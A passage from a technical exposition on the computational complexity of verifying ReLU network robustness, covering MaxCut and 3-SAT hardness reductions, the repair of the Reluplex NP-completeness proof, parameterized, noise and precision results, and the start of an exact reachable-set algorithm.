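A graph consists of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A cut splits the nodes into two groups. The size of the cut is the number of edges between the groups, and MaxCut(G) is the size of the largest cut of the graph G. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is NP-complete, meaning the problem is NP-hard and in NP.

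Soltanalian encodes a graph in a network with one input per node. The network computes

g(x) = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges {i, j}.

Each term equals ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), so a single hidden layer with two ReLUs per edge can compute g. Soltanalian works on the box where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, but the argument applies to any L-infinity ball. Let B be the ball of radius ε around the origin. The maximum of g over B is 2ε · MaxCut(G).

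We first show that g attains its maximum over the ball at a corner. Each term of g is convex in each coordinate separately, so g is too. As in the previous section, we can then move each coordinate in turn to one end of its range without lowering g, which takes us to a corner.

The second step matches each corner with a cut by putting node i in the first group if xᵢ = ε and in the second if xᵢ = −ε. An edge inside a group contributes 0 to g, and an edge between the groups contributes 2ε, so the value of g at the corner is 2ε times the size of the cut. Every cut comes from some corner, so the largest value of g at any corner is 2ε · MaxCut(G).

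To get a classifier, let g(x) be the score of the rival class and give the correct class the constant score 2ε(k − 1/2). At the centre g is 0, so the classifier is right there. Its worst margin over the ball is

2ε(k − 1/2 − MaxCut(G)).

If the graph has a cut of size at least k, the worst margin is at most −ε. Otherwise, MaxCut(G) is at most k − 1 and the worst margin is at least ε. The ball therefore contains a misclassified input exactly when the graph has a cut of size k or more. The 1/2 keeps the worst margin away from zero, so ties between the classes do not matter.

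A program can construct this network from a graph in polynomial time, since a graph with n nodes and m edges needs n inputs and 2m ReLUs, and all the hidden weights are −1, 0 or 1. A polynomial-time method for finding worst margins would therefore solve MaxCut, and through it every problem in NP, in polynomial time. The argument also works for a ball with any other centre c, because the biases can replace each xᵢ by xᵢ − cᵢ.

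### The triangle

The smallest interesting example is a triangle, with three nodes and three edges. On the ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is the cube [0, 1]³, six ReLUs compute

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₁|.

At the corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), all nodes are in one group and g is 0. At each of the other six corners, one node is separated from the other two and g is 2. The formula also gives a maximum of 2, because 2ε is 1 and the largest cut of a triangle contains two edges.

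We can also check the example without the corner argument. For any three numbers, the two smaller gaps between them add up to the largest gap, so g is twice the difference between the largest and smallest coordinates, which is at most 2 on the cube. Inputs that are not corners, such as (1, 0.3, 0), can also reach 2, but this doesn't affect the proof, which only requires that at least one corner reaches the maximum.

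To test whether the triangle has a cut of size 2, we set the correct class's score to 1.5. The worst margin is then −0.5, and the input (1, 0, 0) is misclassified. To test for a cut of size 3, we set the score to 2.5. The worst margin is then 0.5, so the classifier is robust on the whole cube.

With 100 nodes, the ball has 2^100 corners, too many to check. The four-variable example, where gradient search stopped at 4 instead of 6, is a weighted instance of the same problem on a cycle of four nodes, where two edges have twice the weight of the other two.

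### Every radius

The construction works for any ε. When the ball is centred at the origin, g has no biases, so g(tx) = t · g(x) for every t ≥ 0, and changing ε only rescales the problem.

Shrinking the ball does not make any neuron stable here, because all 2m pre-activations are zero at the centre.

The theorem also limits attacks. If a fast search always found a misclassified input when the ball contained one, running it on the MaxCut network would determine whether the cut exists, because the search would fail only if there were no such cut. So unless P = NP, every fast deterministic search, including one designed to escape the local maxima that stop PGD, misses misclassified inputs in some balls.

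### A short proof that a violation exists

The yes-or-no version of the worst-case problem, deciding whether the ball contains an input with margin at most zero, also belongs to NP. To show this, we need a short proof for every "yes" answer.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) use the activation pattern as the proof that a checker verifies. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU.

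1. For each ReLU that the pattern lists as on, with pre-activation v and output u, replace u = ReLU(v) by v ≥ 0 and u = v.
2. For each ReLU that the pattern lists as off, replace it by v ≤ 0 and u = 0.
3. Add the 2d inequalities of the ball and the inequality "margin at most zero".
4. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

If the linear program has a solution, that solution contains an input from the ball and the neuron values the network computes on that input. Conversely, any input with margin at most zero has an activation pattern, and the check succeeds with that pattern. If a pre-activation is exactly zero, both versions of the constraint hold, so either bit works.

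For the triangle with the score 1.5, one such pattern has x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃ on and their three opposites off. This pattern requires x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, so g equals 2(x₁ − x₃). The constraints of the linear program are then 1 ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ ≥ 0 and 2(x₁ − x₃) ≥ 1.5, and (1, 0, 0) satisfies them.

Bollig shows the same structure by writing a ReLU network as a logical formula. Each ReLU adds a choice between two sets of linear constraints, and the formula's length is polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is hard only because of these choices. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a program can try every combination of choices and solve the problem in polynomial time.

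The misclassified input itself may be too long to serve as the proof, although a checker could verify it by running the network on it. A proof must be short, and the coordinates of an input are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. Even a small network can require many digits. The k-fold tent map outputs 1 only at odd multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, so if only an output of 1 counts as a violation, every violating input needs k binary digits after the point.

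Linear programming also closes this gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. In their 2022 journal version, Sälzer and Lange conclude from this that if a violating input exists, then one with a short description exists. This requires rational weights, which any network stored on a computer has.

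### Proving that there is none

Deciding whether a ball contains a violating input is therefore NP-complete. Safety is the opposite question, whether every input in the ball has a positive margin. A violating input or its activation pattern is a short proof of a "no" answer. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and the safety question is coNP-complete.

Nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of safety, and there probably isn't one. If every safe network and ball had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the safety question would be in NP. Because the question is coNP-complete, NP and coNP would then be equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, though NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

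You can prove that a graph has a cut with 1,000 edges by listing the two groups of nodes, since anyone can then count the edges between them. Proving that it has no such cut requires an argument that covers every possible split. This is simple for some graphs. For example, a triangle has no cut with 3 edges because two of its three nodes must share a group. But no known kind of argument stays short for all graphs.

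*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks. When the algorithm cannot settle a query directly, it picks a ReLU and treats the on and off cases separately, which produces a tree of cases. A solution at any leaf proves that a violation exists, but proving safety requires showing that no leaf has a solution.

Each contradictory leaf has a short proof that its linear program has no solution, namely a combination of the inequalities that adds up to something false, such as 0 ≥ 1. A tree with few leaves would therefore be a short proof of safety. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks must then need a number of leaves that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. A better rule for choosing which ReLU to split can shrink many trees but, under the same assumption, cannot bring all of them down to polynomial size.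 *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that the number of subproblems in branch and bound, the modern form of this case-splitting, can grow exponentially in the worst case.

### The first proof and its repair

In the appendix of their 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues were also the first to claim that the problem is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but each half of the proof had a gap.

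The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

The network has one input xᵢ per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value q = xᵢ, or q = 1 − xᵢ if it is negated. Each clause becomes a gadget, meaning a small piece of network with a fixed job, that computes

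1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this expression equals 1 for a clause with at least one true literal and 0 for a clause with none. Its sum over all m clauses equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

A box also contains fractions, however, and they spoil the encoding. If every input is 1/2, the literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so every gadget outputs 1 whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with a further gadget for each input, which computes

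z = ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ)

for a small constant δ. They required z to lie between 0 and δ and claimed that this forces x to be within δ of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange point out that z = 0 at x = 2δ, and that for δ up to 1/2 every x between 0 and 1 gives a z in the allowed range. The requirement therefore excludes none of these values, so the input with every coordinate at 1/2 passes all the tests even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

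Katz and colleagues corrected this in an extended version of their paper by requiring z to be at least δ/2, which does keep x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired it independently with the gadget

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2. It is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring a value of exactly zero leaves just the two truth values.

The other gap was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the short proof, but did not explain why a violating input with a short description should exist. According to Sälzer and Lange, the extended version has the same gap. Using an activation pattern as the proof avoids the gap, and the linear programming argument of 2022 fills it by showing that if there is a violating input, there is one with a short description.

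Sälzer and Lange found a related mistake in another NP-completeness proof, by Ruan and colleagues. That proof treats every negative number as "false", although adding the same number to two negative numbers can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 gives a negative number, but adding 2 to −1 gives a positive one.

### One layer, one output, any input set

The repaired 3-SAT network has several layers, and its output conditions cover several numbers at once. Sälzer and Lange then reduced it to one hidden layer and a single output. Over the box [0, 1]ⁿ, their network computes

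(the sum of |xᵢ − 1/2| over all variables) − (the sum of ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) over all clauses).

The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only at a corner. The second sum is never negative, and at a corner it equals the number of false clauses. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Setting every input to 1/2 makes the first sum 0, so the earlier loophole no longer works. The network has 2n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses, and whether its output can reach n/2 is again a question about a maximum over an L-infinity ball.

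The problem stays NP-hard under several restrictions that might be expected to make it easy. It is NP-hard when every weight and bias is one of three values −c, 0 and d, for any positive rational c and d. It is also NP-hard when each ReLU reads only one input, provided that conditions can be placed on many outputs at once.

That last hardness result, for general reachability, does not carry over to minimising a single margin computed with one hidden layer. If every ReLU takes only one input, the margin is a sum of functions of one variable each, so a program can minimise it one coordinate at a time. Each ReLU in the MaxCut network takes two inputs, which is enough to make minimising a single margin hard.

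Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below a fixed threshold on a fixed set of inputs. This holds for any threshold and any set that contains an open set, such as a Euclidean ball. They describe this case as open before their work, but Sälzer and Lange had settled it over the unit box three years earlier. The new result extends the hardness to other input sets.

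They also use cuts, but the edges have weights that may be negative:

φ(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges {i, j}.

The function φ is positive somewhere exactly when some cut has positive total weight, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete.

With negative weights φ need not be convex in each coordinate, so the corner argument fails. A different argument replaces it. Take a triangle with the weights 2 for the edge {1, 2} and −1 for each of the other two edges, and the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). A threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 separates node 3 from the others, a cut of weight −2. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 separates node 1 from the others, a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying each cut's weight by the length of its range of thresholds gives

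φ(x) = 0.3 · (−2) + 0.5 · 1 = −0.1,

and the definition of φ gives the same number, 2 · 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8. In the same way, every value of φ is a sum of cut weights multiplied by non-negative lengths. It can be positive only if some cut is. Conversely, setting the inputs on one side of a positive cut to 1 and the others to 0 makes φ positive.

Since φ(tx) = t · φ(x) for t ≥ 0, if φ is positive at a point far from the origin, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues choose a point in the interior of the given input set and use the biases to move the origin there. Adding a constant to the output changes the threshold from zero to any other number. The shape of the input set therefore does not matter, and replacing the L-infinity ball with a ball in another norm would not make the problem easy in general.

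### Hard networks and trained networks

All of these networks are built from graphs or formulas rather than trained on data. NP-hardness does not establish how common such networks are or whether training produces them. It also describes how the effort grows as networks get larger, so it gives no running time for any particular network and ball. Soltanalian proves hardness even for networks with random noise in their weights, but states explicitly that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. The hardness of finding the exact answer also does not by itself determine how hard it is to find an approximate one.

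Sälzer and Lange are more pessimistic. They consider it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which the problem is easy, because practical networks easily meet the structural conditions in their proofs. This is convincing for classes defined by depth, number of outputs or allowed weights, since the problem remains hard even under very tight limits on these properties. It is less convincing for classes defined by how the weights were obtained, because a network trained to have few unstable neurons can have the same architecture as a hard one and still be easy to verify.

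In early experiments, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2^300 activation patterns. The number of nested splits always stayed well below 300, so Reluplex could skip large parts of the search tree. But the running time rose steeply with the radius. For one of five test inputs, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. For another input, Reluplex took 135 seconds to find a violation within radius 0.1.

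Later complete verifiers handle much larger networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that the best of them can verify networks with up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes, but only if the networks were trained specifically to be easy to certify.

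## What the difficulty depends on: dimension, depth, width, precision and noise

The MaxCut network has only one hidden layer, so the worst margin can be hard to find even in shallow networks. But the network has more inputs and ReLUs for larger graphs, and its weights are exact whole numbers. Limiting one of these quantities, or adding noise to the weights, might make the problem easier.

### Few unstable neurons

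An algorithm can find the worst margin by listing the activation patterns that occur in the ball and solving one linear program for each. It builds the list by going through the neurons layer by layer. For each partial pattern found so far, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest pre-activation of the next neuron, and splits the pattern in two only if zero lies strictly between these values. With u unstable neurons, the list has at most 2^u patterns.

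The total work is therefore at most 2^u times a polynomial in the size of the network. With u = 10 there are at most 1,024 patterns, even if the ball has thousands of dimensions. This bound makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in u, which means that some algorithm solves it in time f(u) times a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on u. In general f may grow very fast, but the algorithm can still handle large networks when u is small.

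### Few inputs

Listing linear regions also works when the network has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes an algorithm that stores each region's inequalities and the network's affine function there. The algorithm splits the input space one layer at a time, so its running time follows the bound on the number of regions. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of width n, it takes n^(Ld) steps, up to a polynomial factor. Solving one linear program per region then gives the worst margin over the ball.

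This is polynomial time if d and L are constants, but it is not fixed-parameter tractability, because d appears in the exponent of n. For n = 1,000, d = 10 and one hidden layer, n^d is 10^30, while a running time of 2^d · n² would be about a billion steps. For the collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the bound n^(Ld) is about 10^51. These networks probably have far fewer regions. The single-layer formula, which roughly matched Gaines and Bi's region counts for most of their small networks, gives about 20 billion regions.

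Until 2026, nobody knew whether an algorithm could keep d out of the exponent. The paper shows that this is very unlikely, even for one hidden layer, because the problem is W[1]-hard in d. W[1]-hardness is evidence against fixed-parameter tractability, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. The standard W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique of size k in a graph, meaning k nodes that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k nodes takes about N^k steps in a graph with N nodes, and no known algorithm runs in time f(k) times a fixed power of N, where f depends only on k.

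The proof uses a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Every node gets a positive whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would not work, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

For each node of colour c, with number w, the network adds a narrow spike to its output:

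8 ReLU(x_c − w + 1/8) − 16 ReLU(x_c − w) + 8 ReLU(x_c − w − 1/8).

This expression is 1 at x_c = w and falls to 0 when x_c is 1/8 away from w. For each edge between nodes of two different colours, the network adds a similar spike as a function of the sum of the two inputs. This spike is centred on the sum of the two node numbers and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4 from that centre.

Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. If edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13 and 4 to 13, the input (1, 4, 13) is at the top of three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. If we replace the edge from 4 to 13 with one from 8 to 13, the graph has no coloured clique and the maximum output drops to 5.

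In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if there is a coloured clique and at least 1 lower if there is none. To see why, suppose the output is less than 1 below k + k(k − 1)/2. Each colour and each pair of colours contributes at most 1, so every contribution must be positive. Each input x_c is then within 1/8 of the number of some node of colour c, which selects k nodes. For any two selected nodes, the sum of the corresponding inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the node numbers. Since different pairs of nodes have different whole-number sums, the edge spikes do not overlap, and the pair's contribution can be positive only if an edge joins the two nodes. The selected nodes therefore form a clique.

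The network uses three ReLUs per node and three per edge, so a larger graph makes it wider without adding inputs, whereas the MaxCut reduction needed one input per node. All the node numbers fit in a box with equal sides, which is an L-infinity ball, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for worst margins would also give one for cliques.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, gives a bound on the exponent itself. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm finds the worst margin in ρ(d) · N^o(d) steps for any function ρ, where N is the length of the network's description. The listing algorithm is then close to the best possible, although its exponent could still improve by a constant factor.

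With L hidden layers, the problem is W[L]-hard. W[L] is level L of the W-hierarchy, which ranks problems using the task of satisfying a logic circuit with exactly k inputs set to true. At level L, the circuits have bounded depth and at most L gates with three or more inputs on any path. For L ≥ 2, the proof uses the network's inputs to encode which k variables are true. The first hidden layer converts this encoding into truth values, and each later layer, including the output, evaluates one level of "and" or "or" gates.

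The paper studies small d partly because realistic data may lie close to a low-dimensional surface. That reason does not apply to an L-infinity ball around an image, which has the full dimension d because every pixel can change.

### One input and many layers

With a single input and constant depth, the listing algorithm runs in polynomial time. If the depth can grow, the number of pieces can be exponential, as in the tent map. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that the worst-case problem is then NP-hard even for d = 1.

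The idea is to pack many choices into the digits of one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we ask whether setting exactly three of them to true satisfies it. The input 472 stands for the variables 4, 7 and 2. To read the first digit, the network adds up nine steps, one for each a from 1 to 9:

ReLU(2(x − 100a) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − 100a)).

Each step is 0 up to 100a − 1/2 and 1 from 100a onwards. For x = 472, four of the steps equal 1, so the hundreds digit is 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and extracts the 7 from the remaining 72 in the same way. Once the network has all the digits, a few more layers evaluate the formula.

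Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce fractional digits. These don't affect the result, because the part that evaluates the formula can have a positive output for any real inputs only if some choice of variables satisfies the formula.

The depth grows with the number of true variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the depth L when the input dimension d is fixed, and in proportion to d when L is fixed.

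### Narrow networks

The digit-reading network needs more neurons per layer as the number of variables grows. Two preprints from 2026 address whether the problem becomes easy when the width is fixed and very small. One covers networks that process each input once, and the other mainly covers networks that feed their output back in as the next input.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete at width 4 for a single pass with one input between 0 and 1. The problem is easy at width 1 because the output is monotone over the interval, so the worst margin is at an endpoint. Widths 2 and 3 remain open. The worst piece is not necessarily hard to find at width 2, even though the tent map already produces exponentially many pieces at that width.

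The proof stores a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four assignments become 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. No valid code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network's output can change gradually there. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network is continuous.

Width 3 is enough for NP-completeness if only valid codes count as inputs. But a ball also contains the numbers between those codes, and small deviations from a valid code can grow exponentially as the network evaluates the clauses. Bournez and colleagues therefore construct a width-2 network that outputs zero only for inputs very close to one of the 2^n valid codes. It folds the interval repeatedly, much as the tent map does. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the result to the final output as an error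 signal, which rules out invalid inputs.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a fixed width-4 network F that maps the box [0, 1]⁴ to itself. They ask whether some x in a given starting box ever enters a target region when F is applied repeatedly. This question matters for a neural controller in a feedback loop, where the reachable set after t steps is the image of the starting box under t applications of F.

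The difficulty depends on the time limit T:

| Time limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

The notation matters because writing a limit of a million steps takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time.

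The proof makes F simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Two coordinates store the tape and the machine's state in base-4 digits, and another is working memory. The fourth coordinate rises above zero and stays there if the machine reads an invalid digit. A network cannot correct invalid inputs first, because every continuous map from a convex set into the set of valid codes is constant.

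The undecidability result does not apply to a single pass through a finite network, where the problem is always in NP because a solution can be verified by checking an activation pattern. As a corollary, Bournez and colleagues also prove that the single-pass problem is NP-complete at width 4, so this result has two different proofs from overlapping groups of authors.

### Approximate answers

An NP-hard maximum may still be easy to approximate. In the MaxCut network, suppose we choose a corner of the ball by tossing a coin for each coordinate. The two ends of an edge land in different groups with probability 1/2, so on average the corner cuts half the edges. No cut contains more than all the edges, so the average value of g is at least half its maximum. A deterministic method gives the same guarantee by placing the nodes one at a time, each in the group that cuts more of its edges to the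 nodes already placed.

This does not settle whether the classifier is robust. If the method finds g = 6, the maximum lies between 6 and 12. With a constant score of 9 for the correct class, the worst margin could be anywhere from 3 to −3. Soltanalian also notes that approximating MaxCut beyond a certain constant factor is itself NP-hard, which limits how much the guarantee can improve.

If the output weights may be negative and a constant may be added to the output, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum within any multiplicative factor unless P = NP. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output of the clique network makes its maximum 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of a positive maximum would return at least 0.001 in the first case and no positive value in the second, so it would solve the clique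 problem exactly. The same argument works for any factor. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that such an approximation is also W[1]-hard in d.

The argument depends on where zero lies, because subtracting a constant from the output leaves the best input unchanged but can make a small relative error very large. But for margins, zero separates correct classification from misclassification, so any multiplicative guarantee on the worst margin would decide robustness.

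An additive guarantee, such as "within 0.1 of the true value", avoids this problem but is not generally achievable either. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant error is NP-hard, even at width 4.

### Lipschitz constants

Another way to avoid the exact problem is to bound how fast the margin can change. The Lipschitz constant K of the margin is the largest ratio of a change in the margin to the L-infinity norm of the change in the input. No input in the ball is further than ε from the centre, so the worst margin is at least the margin at the centre minus εK.

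This bound can be loose even if K is known exactly. On [−1, 1], the function 0.5 + |x| has K = 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.5, at the centre, but the bound is −0.5.

Computing K also means searching through linear regions, because for a ReLU network K is the largest L1 norm of the gradient over all of them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that computing K exactly is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d for networks with one hidden layer. The result holds for every Lp norm, while earlier work had proved NP-hardness only for the Euclidean norm.

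In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) had already shown that the local Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate for the L1 and L-infinity norms. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows even slightly slower than linearly with the size of the network. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them, which is among the hardest problems to approximate.

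With two hidden layers, a simpler argument rules out approximating K within any multiplicative factor. Passing the output of the shifted clique network through one more ReLU gives a function that is zero everywhere if there is no clique, so K = 0, and positive somewhere if there is one, so K > 0. Any such approximation would therefore reveal whether there is a clique.

Fast methods can still compute upper bounds on K, which give valid bounds on the margin. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) enclose the possible gradients in zonotopes to bound K for image-generating networks. The hardness results imply that no fast method can guarantee a tight bound for every network.

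The difficulty depends heavily on the signs of the weights. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, the network computes a convex function. Computing the L1 Lipschitz constant then takes polynomial time. Computing the L-infinity constant takes 2^d times a polynomial, so that problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks so far rely on exact coincidences. In the MaxCut network, for example, all pre-activations are zero at the centre of the ball. Perhaps a small random change to every weight would destroy these coincidences and make the problem easy. The same idea explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although some specially built inputs make it slow.

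Soltanalian argues that noise does not help in this way, in a single-author technical report from July 2026. The proof begins with a network for 3-SAT that has one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. A clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, defined as in the earlier 3-SAT proofs, contributes

(2/3)[ReLU(q₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(q₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(q₃ − 1/2)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3).

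At a corner of the box [0, 1]ⁿ, each true literal adds 1/3 through the first part. The last ReLU subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it has at least one true literal and 0 if it has none.

Inputs between the corners cannot do better than the corners. To show this, we can round each coordinate to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, and compare each clause's contribution before and after rounding.

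If the clause is false after rounding, none of its literal values exceeded 1/2 before rounding, so the first three ReLUs were all 0. The last ReLU can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0.

A clause that is true after rounding contributed at most 1/3. For any q between 0 and 1, (2/3)ReLU(q − 1/2) is at most q/3, so the first part of the formula is at most s = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3. The whole contribution is therefore at most s − ReLU(s − 1/3), which never exceeds 1/3.

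Rounding therefore never lowers the output. If the formula has m clauses and u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied, the maximum over the box is exactly

(m − u*)/3.

The input with every coordinate at 1/2, which invalidated the first published NP-completeness proof, gives only −m/6 here. A small example consists of all eight clauses that contain three given variables, each either negated or not. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the maximum is 7/3. Soltanalian also checked the formula against an exact solver on 18 random instances with up to 188 ReLUs, and the results agreed up to rounding error.

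The proof can withstand noise only if the gap between the two possible answers is large. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network's maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold of 19m/60 is at least m/60 away from either. Approximating the maximum to within 10% is therefore also NP-hard for these networks, even without shifting the zero point of the output.

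The noise model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then rounds the results to a fine grid and clips them to [−2, 2]. Changing one weight or bias by t moves the output by at most 2t anywhere in the box, and these sensitivities sum to at most 23m over all weights and biases. The average size of the noise on each one is about 0.8 · 2⁻¹¹, so the expected shift of the output is at most about 0.009m. This is well below the gap of m/60, or about 0.017m. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

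The gap grows with m at the same rate as the possible shift, so one noise level works for networks of every size. If the gap were fixed, the shift could exceed it once m was large enough.

So no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

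The noise is small compared with the weights, whose sizes in this construction are mostly between 1/3 and 1. The proof, with the constants it uses, fails at a little under twice this noise level, so it remains open whether much larger noise would make these networks easy.

The problem becomes harder if an adversary chooses the changes to the weights, for instance by causing memory faults. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) asks whether some input and some choice of parameters within given ranges can produce a forbidden output. Answering this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs. Such networks are affine and easy to analyse when the weights are fixed, but when the weights are also unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns and linear programming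 no longer applies.

### Finite precision

All the results above assume exact arithmetic, but computers store each number in a limited number of bits. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found that verifying networks evaluated in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for bit-vector specifications, which place conditions on the bits of the numbers. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than both.

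The ball-and-margin question is simpler than this general case. At a fixed precision, such as 32 bits per number, a misclassified input has a short description, and running the network once confirms the misclassification. The question therefore stays in NP.

Low-precision arithmetic does not remove the hardness of the MaxCut network. On the box [0, 1]ⁿ, the network's worst margin is either at most −1/2 or at least 1/2, so rounding errors that add up to less than 1/2 cannot change the answer. The number of bits needed to keep the errors this small grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph.

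The constructions with one input depend much more on precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a program to try them all. It can hold at most 16 base-4 digits, so the width-4 network could encode at most 16 variables. The undecidability result also needs unlimited precision. Four 32-bit coordinates have at most 2^128 joint states, so repeatedly applying F must eventually return to an earlier state, and a long enough simulation would settle the question for any starting point.

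*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds a similar divide for networks that process each input separately and add up the results. The problem is to decide whether a prediction stays the same when some of the inputs vary freely. This takes polynomial time if each input can take only a constant number of values, because a program can optimise every component by trying them all, but it is coNP-hard for continuous inputs.

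## Exact descriptions of the set and their size

Finding the worst margin is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no exact description of the reachable set can be both quick to produce and easy to use for every network. A program can list the polytopes that make up the set, which may take very long but makes questions about the set easy to answer. It can instead write a single compact formula for the set, which is quick, but answering a question about the set then requires a search.

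### Splitting and clamping

The explicit method turns the union-of-polyhedra theorem into an algorithm. It starts with a list containing only the ball and processes each hidden layer as follows.

1. Apply the layer's affine map to every polytope in the list.
2. Use linear programs to find the range of each pre-activation over each polytope.
3. Go through the neurons one at a time. If a neuron is on throughout a polytope, leave the polytope alone. If it is off throughout, set that coordinate to zero. Otherwise cut the polytope where the pre-activation is zero, keep the positive half as it is, and set the coordinate to zero in the other half.
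4. Drop every piece that a linear program shows to be empty.

The last affine map then turns the list into the reachable set. The polytopes do not interact, so many processors can share the work.

A small network from Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, shows the steps. Its ball has radius 1 around (1, 1), so both inputs run from 0 to 2. The first layer has the pre-activations

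2x₁ + 0.5, x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5.

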